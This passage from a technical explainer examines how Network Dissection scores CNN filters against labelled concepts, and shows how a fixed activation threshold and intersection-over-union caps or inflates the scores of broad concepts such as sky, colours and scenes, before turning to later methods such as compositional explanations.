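# Why filter-level concept maps lose accuracy for broad concepts, and what limits concept probing in larger vision networks

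## Matching a filter to a concept, and what makes a concept broad

Concept localisation examines what the internal components of an image-recognition network respond to. A researcher takes one component of a trained network and a set of images in which people have marked concepts such as sky, dogs and wheels, then scores how closely the marked regions for each concept match the places where the component responds. Scores are often low for concepts loosely called broad, such as sky, and the procedure becomes slow and incomplete in large networks. A low score may reflect the network or the scoring method. To tell which, we need to look closely at the procedure and at the word "broad", which covers three different properties.

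### Filters, activation maps and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has many filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter in the first layer might cover 3 by 3 pixels, with a separate weight for red, green and blue at each pixel, so 27 weights in all. The layer places the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products to get one number. If the number is negative, the layer usually sets it to zero. The layer then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

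These numbers, laid out by position, form the filter's activation map, which is high where the image fits the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps, and the next layer's filters work on that stack of maps just as the first layer's filters worked on the three colour channels. Here, "filter" means one such output channel of a convolutional layer. "Unit" is broader and means any single coordinate of a layer's output, including neurons in networks without filters.

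Each value in an activation map depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. For the 3 by 3 filter in the first layer, this is 3 by 3 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer combines nine neighbouring positions from the first, whose overlapping fields span 5 by 5 pixels. The field keeps growing with depth, and grows faster once the network starts to shrink its maps by skipping positions or merging neighbours. The shrinking also makes deep maps coarse. AlexNet, the 2012 network behind much of the early work on this subject, takes in a 227 by 227 pixel image, but each of the 256 maps in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, is only 13 by 13.

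Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its final answers, and nobody decides in advance what each filter will respond to. Some filters end up responding to things a person would recognise. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, describe a network trained to classify places, in which one filter picks out table lamps. Naming such a filter provides a small part of an explanation. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), uses filter names to explain single predictions. In one case, a classifier mistook a picture of gardening for "cutting vegetables", and the paper traces the error to a filter that responded to the ground as if it were a table.

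Later papers have used the method in medicine and neuroscience. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies it to a medical network, where it is useful to know whether separate filters respond to swelling and to dead tumour tissue or the same filters respond to both. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* adapts it to describe in words what small volumes of the brain's visual cortex respond to, using networks trained to predict those responses.

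### Network Dissection, step by step

Network Dissection treats every filter as a crude way to outline every concept, and scores how accurate the outlines are. It needs a probe dataset, a set of labelled images on which to compare filters with concepts. Bau and colleagues built one called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled") by merging five existing collections. It holds 63,305 images with labels in six categories.

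| Category | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | marked pixels |

The six counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, probably because some concepts belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with their paper assigns each label a primary category, the one in which it has the most coverage. This step would be unnecessary if every label belonged to only one category.

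People drew most of the object, part and material regions. A program labelled the colours by giving each pixel the most probable of eleven colour names. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A label had to occur in at least ten images to be included. A label's concept mask is everything it marks in an image.

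With the dataset in hand, the procedure runs every image through the network and stores each filter's activation map. It does not train or alter anything. Next it needs to decide when a filter counts as active. For filter k it sets the activation threshold T_k so that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the filter's activation at any location in any image of the dataset. In AlexNet's conv5 a filter yields 169 values per image, hence about 10.7 million over Broden, and some 53,000 of them exceed the threshold. That is less than one location per image on average. Each filter has its own threshold, so a filter with strong responses everywhere and a filter with weak ones both end up active on 0.5% of locations. Zhou and colleagues chose so tight a level in order to bring out what a filter responds to most specifically, though the fixed allowance also puts a ceiling on the score that a very common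 concept can reach.

A 13 by 13 grid does not line up with a mask drawn in pixels, so the procedure enlarges the activation map to the size of the mask. It places each grid value at the centre of its receptive field, then uses bilinear interpolation to fill in each new point with a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. It then applies the threshold to the enlarged map. Every pixel at or above T_k belongs to the concept map, the region that the filter marks as containing the concept.

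The score is intersection over union, or IoU. Write M_k(x) for the concept map of filter k in image x, and L_c(x) for the mask of concept c in the same image. Then

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images. The top is the area that map and mask share. The bottom is the area that either of them covers. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match on every image, and 0 means no overlap anywhere.

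In this toy example, a 4 by 4 pixel image contains a dog. In the grid below, D marks dog pixels that the filter misses, F marks pixels that the filter selects outside the dog, and B marks dog pixels that the filter selects.

```
.  .  .  .
.  B  D  D
F  B  B  D
.  .  .  .
```

The dog covers six pixels and the filter marks four. They share three and together cover seven, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. Three of the filter's four pixels are correct, but the IoU is below one half because both the pixel the filter wrongly marked and the three dog pixels it missed lower it.

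A second image shows a kitchen with no dog, and the filter marks two pixels in it by mistake. The shared area stays at three and the union grows to nine, so the score falls to 0.33. Averaging the two images' separate scores would have given 0.21. Network Dissection pools the pixels from all images before dividing, so an image with a large dog area affects the score more than an image with a small one.

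Whether the kitchen image counts depends on its labels. Broden's sources labelled different things, so a close-up of chequered cloth from the texture collection has no object labels, even if a dog's ear appears in the corner. For each concept, Bau and colleagues therefore sum only over images with at least one label of the same category. If the kitchen image has labels for a sink and a table, it is included and the dog score is 0.33. If it had only a texture label, it would be excluded and the score would stay at 0.43. The rule is sensible, but it means that texture and object scores are calculated on different sets of images. The threshold still comes from the whole of Broden.

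In the last step, a filter counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the filter gets the label of the one with the highest IoU.

This cut-off is low: if map and mask have the same area, they need to share less than 8% of it. Even the best filters score well below what the word "detector" suggests. The project page of *Network Dissection* shows ten selected filters from a ResNet, a much deeper network than AlexNet, with scores from 0.087 to 0.293. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off because moving it changes how many filters pass but not how the networks rank. That is a fair defence for comparing networks, but it gives less reason to believe that a particular filter with a score of 0.05 represents chairs.

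One experiment suggests that the scores reflect something real about single filters. Bau and colleagues took the 256 filters of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation. The rotation loses no information, so a network can classify just as well from the mixtures, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If any direction in the layer were as easy to name as any other, mixing should have made no difference. The result doesn't show that one filter holds the whole of a concept, and Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that the method cannot identify groups of filters that represent a concept jointly. Later methods such as Net2Vec were designed to do this.

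### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues also had human raters evaluate the labels, using an AlexNet trained on places. They compared the labels with human descriptions of the same filters from an earlier study, in which three people looked at the image patches that activated a filter most and each wrote a short phrase. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid. They excluded filters without a valid phrase, leaving 194 of 256 at conv5 and 57 of 96 at conv1, the first layer.

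In the test, a rater saw fifteen images with highlighted patches and one phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Zhou and colleagues report that they randomly mixed the human phrases with the method's labels and did not tell raters which was which. At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human phrases. At conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. At the three layers in between, they accepted between 50% and 60% of the method's labels. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, which has good words for only a minority of the simple colours and patterns that early filters respond to.

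The 71% needs some care because it applies only to filters that people could already describe, about three quarters of the layer, and because raters saw only the images to which each filter responded most strongly. The human check can therefore test whether a name fits where the filter is active, but not whether the filter covers the concept. For example, if a filter responded only to a thin strip of sky above the horizon, all its top patches would show sky and a rater would accept the label. The filter would still miss nearly all the sky in the dataset, and its IoU would be tiny.

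Zhou and colleagues' results by concept type support this. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the method's labels for scene filters and 81% of the human phrases. There were only 21 scene filters, so the gap is a single filter, and the method did about as well as people on scenes. It did much worse on textures, where raters accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones.

The IoU scores show nearly the opposite. MIT's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists scores for conv5 of a place-trained AlexNet. Of the 99 filters at or above the cut-off, 51 are matched to objects, 36 to textures and only five to scenes, although Broden has ten times as many scene labels as texture labels and the network was trained solely to recognise scenes. The highest scene score is 0.06, for "cockpit".

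### Three ways for a concept to be broad

A scene label is as broad as a concept can be in one sense, because it covers the whole image. "Broad" has at least two other senses, and concepts are broad in one sense but not another often enough that the distinction matters.

A concept can be large, meaning it fills much of each image it appears in. It can be widespread, meaning it covers a high fraction of all the pixels evaluated (its pixel share). Or it can be general, covering many kinds of thing, as "animal" covers dogs, herons and beetles.

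A little arithmetic connects size and spread. If all images have the same number of pixels, then

pixel share = (fraction of images that contain the concept) × (average fraction of the image it fills when present)

A concept can therefore be widespread because it is large, because it appears in many images, or because it is moderately large and moderately common. The averages in Broden are enough for rough figures for a typical scene, texture and colour. The scene and texture figures assume one such label per image.

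| Typical label | Fraction of the image filled when present | Fraction of Broden's images | Pixel share under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 100% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Texture | 100% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Colour | about 10% | 94% | 9% |

Broden gives every pixel exactly one of eleven colour names, so the pixel shares behind the colour row add up to 100% and average a little over 9%. The last column uses only the images that count for each category, so a scene's share there is more than three times its share of the whole dataset.

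"Street" is one of the scene labels. It is as large as a concept can be, and it is not very widespread. It is an everyday scene, so it probably occurs in far more than 38 images, but it would need over 6,000 to cover a tenth of Broden. A "shoe shop" won't come anywhere near that. (The same word can behave quite differently in another category. The list from MIT has "skyscraper" both as a scene, where the label covers the entire picture, and as an object, where it covers only the building.)

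"Black" is the reverse case. Nearly every photograph contains some black, as shadow, hair, tyres or print. It may fill the frame in a night scene but appear only as a few scattered specks in a photograph of a sunny beach. Its total area across the dataset is therefore large, even though it covers only a small part of many images.

"Animal" poses a different difficulty because it is broad in the sense of being general. Counting can show how large or widespread a concept is, but judging that "animal" is more general than "dog" requires knowing what the words mean. An animal can fill almost none of a photograph, like a bird on a distant wire, or nearly all of it, like a cat in a portrait. The one firm link to the other senses of breadth is that "animal" must be at least as widespread as "dog" and every other kind of animal, since every dog pixel is also an animal pixel. It need not be more widespread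 than "wall", which is a far narrower concept.

Broden is somewhat short on general terms by design. When Bau and colleagues merged labels by their synonyms, they left out 29 words they judged too general, such as "machine" for a car. But filters don't always match the remaining labels. Bau and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet, another network of the period, that responds to both horses and dogs. Broden has no suitable label for the pair, so the method has to score the filter against "horse" and "dog" separately, and each time it counts responses to the other animal as mistakes.

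Sky, the usual example of a broad concept, takes up a large area in most outdoor photographs and appears often in any dataset with many of them. But it isn't a general concept, because there is more or less one kind of sky. A low score for sky is therefore not evidence about general concepts, and by itself it can't show whether the cause is the area sky covers in each image or the number of images it appears in.

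The literature mixes these senses of "broad". Zhou and colleagues write that with a looser activation threshold, filters match "general concepts such as colors, textures, and large regions". Neither colours nor textures are general in the way that "animal" is. Colours are widespread but mostly not large. Textures in Broden are large because, by convention, the label covers the whole image, but they are not especially widespread.

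A claim about broad concepts can therefore be true in one sense of "broad" and false in another. MIT's scores for conv5 give mixed support to the claim that filters match broad concepts badly. The best filter named for a car reaches 0.19, while the best one named for sky falls just short of the cut-off and rounds to 0.04. The only filter named "white" reaches 0.01, and the only one named for a street scene reaches 0.03. These low scores fit the claim for widespread and for large concepts. But "grass" reaches 0.13 and "mountain" 0.14, and both tend to take up a good part of a landscape, so size alone can't explain sky's low score. "Red" reaches 0.08, even though it is a colour like white. "Food" and "plant", which are about as general as Broden's labels get, reach 0.10 and 0.09, more than twice the score of sky.

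These scores come from one layer of one old network, and the list names each filter only for the concept it matches best, so a filter named for something else might match sky a little better. The choice of layer matters too. In MIT's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a list for the middle layer conv3, a filter named for sky reaches 0.07. The score for sky is lower at conv5, although deeper layers are supposed to have better object detectors, which is easy to believe for cars or aeroplanes.

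## Why a fixed activation threshold caps the score of widespread concepts

Because Network Dissection makes every filter active on just 0.5% of locations, a filter could place all its active pixels on sky and still miss nearly all the sky in the dataset. The calculation below gives the resulting upper limit on the filter's IoU. It doesn't appear in *Network Dissection*, but it uses only the paper's threshold and formula.

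### The ceiling

Let q be the share of the evaluated pixels that a filter marks, and p the pixel share of the concept. The area that the concept map and the concept mask have in common can't be larger than the smaller of the two. The area that either of them covers can't be smaller than the larger of the two. So

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

A filter reaches this ceiling only if one region lies entirely inside the other.

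If a filter is active on 0.5% of all pixels (q = 0.005) and a concept covers a fifth of them (p = 0.20), the score can be at most 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, even if every pixel the filter marks belongs to the concept. That is below the detector cut-off of 0.04. Solving 0.005/p = 0.04 gives p = 0.125, so no filter with this q can qualify as a detector for a concept that covers an eighth or more of the pixels.

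If Broden's 63,305 images were all the same size, 0.5% of their pixels would fill about 317 images.

| Pixel share of the concept | Area in whole Broden images | Highest possible IoU at q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 317 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 633 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 3,165 | 0.10 |
| 9.1% | 5,755 | 0.055 |
| 12.5% | 7,913 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 12,661 | 0.025 |

The maximum possible score falls as a concept's coverage moves above or below 0.5% of pixels. Rare concepts are limited because the filter has to be active on more pixels than the concept covers, but their maximum scores are still much further above the cut-off than those of very common concepts.

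Colours are the clearest example. The pixel shares of Broden's eleven colours average 1/11, or 9.1%, and a colour with exactly that share could score at most 0.055, barely above the cut-off. More common colours have an even lower maximum. At least one colour must have a share of 1/11 or more, so its score can't exceed 0.055 no matter what the network has learned.

A typical scene label fills all 38 of its images, and a filter is active on an area equal to 317 images, which is more than enough to cover them. Under evaluation, the scene takes up about 0.2% of pixels, which caps its score at about 0.43. The best scene score in AlexNet's conv5 is far below that, so something other than this cap must be keeping scene scores down.

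### Why the ceiling is not exact

The 0.5% applies to all of Broden, and a filter may be active more often on the images that count towards an object's score than elsewhere. If a fraction f of the dataset's pixels counts towards the score, q can rise to as much as 0.005/f. Suppose that half the images have object labels and a filter is active only on those. It then marks 1% of the evaluated pixels, which doubles the maximum score for every concept that covers more than 1% of them. An object that covers a fifth of the pixels could score 0.05 and pass. The share above which no concept can pass rises from 12.5% to 25%.

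The cap for objects such as sky and buildings is therefore higher than the simple calculation suggests, though it would be lower for a filter that is active mainly on close-ups of textures, because that filter would mark less than 0.5% of the object images. For colours, the cap is no higher than calculated, because all images count towards their scores.

Upscaling also affects a filter's active area, because the procedure sets the threshold before enlarging the activation map and applies it afterwards. Interpolation turns one high grid value into a peak with sloping sides, and the area above the threshold depends on how steep the slopes are. If a single value's neighbours are all zero, that area is 61% of one grid cell when the value is twice the threshold and 120% when it is three times the threshold. A filter's active area in pixels can therefore be somewhat below or above 0.5%. Bau and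 colleagues don't report the final figure, which is needed to calculate the exact ceiling for a particular filter.

### Do the published scores fit?

The filter lists from MIT don't include the share of pixels each concept covers, but they still allow a partial test, because a concept's score limits how large that share can be. If a filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept scores 0.10 with it, the concept can't cover more than 5% of the pixels. The last column of the table gives this limit for conv5 of the place-trained AlexNet, assuming q = 0.5% and allowing for rounding in the published score.

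| Label | Filters with this name | Best IoU | Largest pixel share that fits the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 0.19 | 2.7% |
| Mountain | 3 | 0.14 | 3.7% |
| Grass | 7 | 0.13 | 4.0% |
| Red | 2 | 0.08 | 6.7% |
| Tree | 9 | 0.06 | 9.1% |
| Building | 6 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Sky | 3 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Blue | 4 | 0.03 | 20% |
| White | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Wall | 0 | none | no limit |

Nothing here contradicts the ceiling. Red comes closest, because its score of 0.08 is above the limit for a colour of average share. That score is possible only if red is less common than the average colour and covers at most 6.7% of the pixels, which is plausible for photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes. No filter is named after black or grey, which one would expect to be far more common.

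The missing wall filter is harder to interpret because the list is consistent with two explanations. Walls fill much of most indoor photographs, so the cap could well have kept "wall" from ever being the best match. The network may also not have learned a wall filter, because nearly every room has walls and they don't help much in telling a kitchen from an office.

The ceiling depends on the concept and the active share, not on the layer, so the lists can be used to check whether the cap alone explains sky's scores. In MIT's list for conv3, one sky filter reaches 0.07. If it is active on 0.5% of the evaluated pixels, sky can cover at most 7.7% of them, and its ceiling is at least 0.065. The best sky filter at conv5 scores just under 0.04, at most about three fifths of its ceiling. The cap lowers sky's score, but the drop from conv3 to conv5 must have another cause, unless the two filters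 differ a lot in how much of the object images they mark.

A self-supervised network, which learns without human labels, shows a similar pattern. In MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, the best sky filter reaches an IoU of 0.05, while the best filter for the scene "ball pit" reaches 0.09. The target in a ball pit picture is as large as sky ever is, but there are very few ball pit pictures.

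Comparing raw scores between concepts is therefore risky. Suppose, for illustration, that sky covers 7% of the evaluated pixels and cars cover 1%. The maximum possible scores would then be 0.07 for sky and 0.50 for cars. The car filter's score of 0.19 is about five times the sky filter's, but the sky filter would have reached just over half of its maximum and the car filter only 38%. Anyone with access to Broden could compute the real shares, which would be worth doing before concluding that a network represents cars better than sky.

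### Choosing the threshold differently

One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this for generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which produce images instead of classifying them. Generated images come without human labels, so a separate segmentation model marked the objects in them. For each pair of filter and concept, the method tries different thresholds t and picks the one that maximises

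I(filter above t; concept present) / H(filter above t, concept present)

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is active reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

To see why this removes the cap, imagine an ideal filter for a concept that covers a fifth of the pixels. Its activation is higher on every pixel of the concept than on any other pixel. With a threshold that leaves 0.5% of pixels active, the IoU is 0.025 and the ratio works out at about 0.015. If the threshold is lowered until 20% are active, map and mask coincide and both numbers are 1. The method would choose the second threshold without anybody having to tell it how common the concept is. (The ratio would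 also be 1 for a filter that was active everywhere except on the concept. IoU would then be zero, so the mistake would be obvious.)

The resulting scores are high. One filter in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with 0.29. The old threshold left only 0.5% of pixels active, so a score of 0.34 would have required tables to cover no more than 1.5% of the pictures. Tables surely cover more than that in dining rooms, so the old threshold could not have produced this score. The high scores don't show that GANs represent objects better than classifiers do, because each generator was trained on one type of room and the method fitted a threshold to every pair of filter and concept. The method did choose the thresholds on separate validation images, though, which limits the advantage from chance matches.

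A drawback of this approach is that a filter has a separate map for each concept, such as one for tables and another for sofas, instead of a single map. Comparing its scores for two concepts therefore means comparing two different regions.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues went back to a single threshold per filter, but a looser one. They counted each filter as active on its top 1% of positions and kept the cut-off of 4%. They used this setting for both a GAN and VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They also defined the threshold on the enlarged maps and used a segmentation model to check every image for all 1,825 concepts. As a result, q is about 1% of the evaluated pixels, and both complications with the ceiling largely disappear.

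Doubling q doubles the ceiling for every concept that covers more than 1% of the pixels. A concept that covers a fifth of them can now reach 0.05, and only concepts that cover 25% or more are certain to fail. If eleven colours again divided up every image, a colour with an average share could reach 0.11. The results go in the expected direction, since filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer match eight colours, whereas only red passed in AlexNet's conv5. But the network and the labels changed along with the threshold, so it is unclear how many of the eight matches are due to the threshold alone.

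A fixed activation level best suits concepts that cover about the same share of the pixels, so the looser setting lowers the ceiling for rare concepts. For a concept that covers 0.3% of the pixels, the ceiling falls from 0.60 when filters are active on 0.5% of the pixels to 0.30 when they are active on 1%. Aeroplanes may be an example. Bau and colleagues' 2017 project page shows an aeroplane filter in a place-trained VGG-16 with a score of 0.150, while the aeroplane filter in the 2020 paper, also from a place-trained VGG-16, scores 0.090. The formula predicts this kind of drop for a concept that covers well under 1% of the pixels, but different labels could explain it just as well.

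### Explaining several ranges of activation

Both remedies still keep only the activations above a single threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) asked what the discarded activations correspond to. They built on Mu and Andreas's compositional explanations, which describe a filter with a short logical formula, such as "black OR blue OR sky", instead of a single label. The explanation is the formula with the highest IoU.

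The clustered version first collects all of a filter's non-zero activations over the dataset, then uses k-means clustering to sort them by value into five groups. The lowest and highest values in each group define a range. For each range, the method maps the pixels whose activation falls inside it and searches for the best formula of three concepts. Each filter gets five explanations, one for each range from its weakest activations to its strongest.

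La Rosa and colleagues ran this method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on places, using labels from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. The lowest range nearly always received a union of colours, or colours mixed with something like sky, and the same few formulas recurred across filters. The team then ran the method on untrained networks, whose filters have learned nothing, and got the same kind of formula in all five ranges. They concluded that these are default labels that the search returns when activations are effectively random.

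| Range | Mean IoU | Filters with a default label | Predictions that change when the range is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The range with the least meaningful labels has the highest scores. A score of 0.27 would be excellent for a car filter under the usual threshold, but here it mostly reflects the inevitable overlap between two large regions. Loosening the threshold to raise the score for sky therefore also brings in much activation unrelated to sky.

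These activations seem to be uninformative because they are close to zero, not because they are the lowest. ResNet18 sets negative values to zero, so the weakest responses fall in the first range. The layer examined in DenseNet161 keeps negative values, so values near zero fall in the middle. Default labels appeared in 95% of cases in the third range and 5% in the first and fifth.

La Rosa and colleagues found what they call progressive specialisation, in which lower activation ranges tend to match general labels such as "building" or "sky" and higher ones match more specific objects. One filter responds to streets throughout its range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Weaker responses also often surround the object that sets off the strongest ones. Other filters are less orderly, such as one that matches windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels.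 The researchers inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the strongest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that both numbers rest on personal judgement.

They also moved a single threshold in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, and recorded which categories the labels came from. As the range widened, colours supplied more of the labels and objects fewer, as the ceiling predicts. With 0.5% of pixels active, an object that covers 1% of pixels can score at most 0.50, and a colour of average coverage at most 0.055. With 20% active, the object's limit falls to 0.05 and the colour's rises to 0.45.

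La Rosa and colleagues considered an explanation of this sort and rejected it, arguing that colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. However, average area measures how large a concept's labelled regions are, and the ceiling depends on how widespread the concept is. The typical colour appears in 94% of Broden's images and the typical object in less than 1%, so their ceilings can be very different even when they take up the same area in a photograph.

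La Rosa and colleagues' other argument is better. When they took an equally wide slice from the bottom of the activations instead of the top, the mix of categories was different. Slices of the same width have the same q, and so the same ceiling for every concept, so the difference must come from what the filters respond to at each level, as they set out to show. The shift in labels probably comes from both the ceiling and the filters' responses.

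### The case for a high threshold

The default labels partly support the tight threshold that Zhou and colleagues chose. If the aim is to name a filter, a method that includes its weakest responses will often label it "black OR blue OR grey". The masking results also favour the strongest activations. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of the network's predictions, nearly as many as masking the whole fifth range, which includes that 0.5%.

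This doesn't make 0.5% the right level. The third and fourth ranges lie below the fifth and almost never receive default labels, but they affect the predictions about as much as the fifth does. The threshold could be lowered somewhat before it included activations that look random. If a filter responds strongly to the strip of sky above the horizon and moderately to the rest, the 0.5% level discards the moderate responses, even though they carry information about sky.

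## Why overlap scores can also flatter broad concepts

Lowering the activation threshold raises the maximum score sky can get, but it also biases scores in favor of broad concepts. Two large regions overlap a good deal even when they are unrelated, and IoU counts that overlap as agreement.

### What a mask with no knowledge scores

A constant mask is a concept map that marks every pixel of every image. Its intersection with the concept mask is the whole concept, and their union is every pixel, so its IoU equals the concept's pixel share p. If sky fills 40% of the pixels in the pictures that contain it, and a researcher evaluates only on those pictures, the constant mask scores 0.40. That is twice the score of the best car filter in AlexNet's conv5, even though the mask ignores what is in the image. Adding an equal number of pictures without sky halves the score to 0.20.

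A mask that marks a random share q of the pixels scores about

IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

which grows with both p and q and reaches p when the mask covers everything.

| Pixel share of the concept | Random mask on 0.5% of pixels | Random mask on 20% of pixels | Constant mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Network Dissection's tight threshold puts it in the second column, where chance adds at most 0.005 to a score, an eighth of the detector cut-off. Its filters' low scores may understate how well they detect sky, but they aren't inflated. Inflation becomes a problem when a method can mark large areas, for example because it includes weak activations or learns its masks.

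In the lowest of the five activation ranges that La Rosa and colleagues examined, for example, the average IoU was 0.27. On average, 54% of the pixels in that range lay inside the label, and 34% of the label's pixels lay inside the range. Two unrelated regions covering 54% and 34% of all pixels would score almost the same, 0.26. The labels in this range were mostly unions of common colours, which could easily cover half of a dataset, so the high score may not reflect any relationship between the activations and the labels.

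A trained probe can also end up predicting a constant mask. Net2Vec, which predicts a concept mask from a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer, had reported average IoU scores below 0.05 for object parts. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, reproduced those scores and pointed out that a constant, all-white mask can achieve them too. The scores are therefore not evidence that the layer contained information about legs or hands, though this doesn't prove that Net2Vec was producing all-white masks.

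Schwalbe got much better results from the same kind of weighted sum by changing how it was trained. The original loss function counted errors pixel by pixel and gave extra weight to the rarer class, which for a small part is the pixels belonging to it. Schwalbe replaced it with a loss that directly measures the overlap of the two masks, and also changed the optimiser, batch size and learning rate. The low scores for parts were therefore at least partly due to the training settings, though they could be mistaken for a limitation of the network.

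The constant mask is harder to beat for large concepts than for small ones. It scores 0.05 for a part that covers 5% of the pixels and 0.40 for a sky that covers 40%. Neither score is evidence that the concept was detected, though 0.40 looks like a success.

IoU also favours large objects for a reason unrelated to chance. If a map overshoots a square object by one pixel on every side, the IoU is 100/144, or 0.69, for an object 10 pixels wide and 0.96 for one 100 pixels wide. Schwalbe had to allow for this when testing whether networks represent body parts equally well in people close to the camera and far from it. The scores differed with distance, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the heavier penalty on small objects.

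### Adding words to the label

A researcher can also enlarge the region the label covers. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) set out to label filters that no single word describes, such as one that responds to water unless it is blue. They joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so this filter's label became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". OR combines the areas of two concept masks, AND keeps only the area they share, and AND NOT removes the second mask's area from the first.

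Their search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. This beam search may not find the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes, but checking every formula would take far too long.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, with the usual 0.5% threshold. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One filter's single-concept label was "bullring". Its ten-term label joined eight kinds of sports ground with OR, including bullrings, baseball fields and tennis courts, and excluded football fields and railings. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) report in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating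 Compositional Explanations of Units* that this filter's IoU rose from 0.049 with the single word to 0.121, 0.157 and finally 0.169 as the formula grew.

It is easy to work out when an extra OR term helps. Say the new term adds a pixels on which the filter is active and e pixels on which it isn't. The a pixels were already in the union, because the filter had marked them, so the score changes from I/U to (I + a)/(U + e). It rises whenever

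a / e > I / U

or in words, when the ratio of active to inactive pixels in the added area is higher than the current IoU. For the bullring filter at 0.049, one active pixel for every twenty inactive ones is enough. A term can therefore be about 95% wrong and still improve the score.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because with a 0.5% threshold, an unrelated concept has one active pixel for every 199 inactive ones. The filter still has to be active about nine times as often in a term's regions as in an average region. Tennis courts and baseball fields presumably meet that requirement. The filter seems to respond to sports grounds in general, which no single label in the vocabulary covers, and the longer formula comes closer to describing them.

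Part of the rise still comes from size. The dataset has 22,210 images, so a filter that is active on 0.5% of the pixels marks an area equal to about 111 whole images. If only ten images showed bullrings, "bullring" could not score above 10/111, or 0.09, however well the filter recognised them. Combining eight kinds of sports ground raises this limit because their total area is closer to the area the filter has to mark.

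With a loose threshold, the same inequality no longer filters out irrelevant terms. If an activation range contains a third of all pixels, an unrelated concept has about one pixel inside the range for every two outside it. Adding that concept raises the IoU whenever the IoU is below 0.5. Larger unrelated concepts add more overlap than smaller ones, so a search limited to three terms will tend to pick the largest concepts available. This would explain why La Rosa and colleagues' untrained networks received labels like "black OR blue OR grey".

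Mu and Andreas had reasons to think that the longer formulas are meaningful. They inspected 128 filters by hand and found a meaningful combination of concepts in 88. Of these, 50 had labels with related meanings, such as several kinds of tower. Another 28 had labels that seemed unrelated but shared a visible feature. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" matched a filter for vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for. The other ten had formulas that narrowed a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The network was also more accurate on images where the better-explained filters were active, and this correlation grew stronger with longer formulas.

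They also report that longer formulas distinguish filters. With single words, 15 filters shared the label "pool table" and only 42% of the labels in use were unique. With three terms, 97% of labels were unique. I/U can't explain that result, but the large number of possible three-term formulas mostly can. Two filters would seldom share a formula even if the last two terms were noise.

### Counting images instead of pixels

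Makinwa and colleagues objected to using IoU both to choose an explanation and to judge it. Their version of the search keeps the shorter formulas in the running, so the best score can't fall as the permitted length grows. They proposed a separate measure, Detection Accuracy, to judge the result:

Detection Accuracy = (images where the filter's map overlaps the label's mask) / (images that contain the label)

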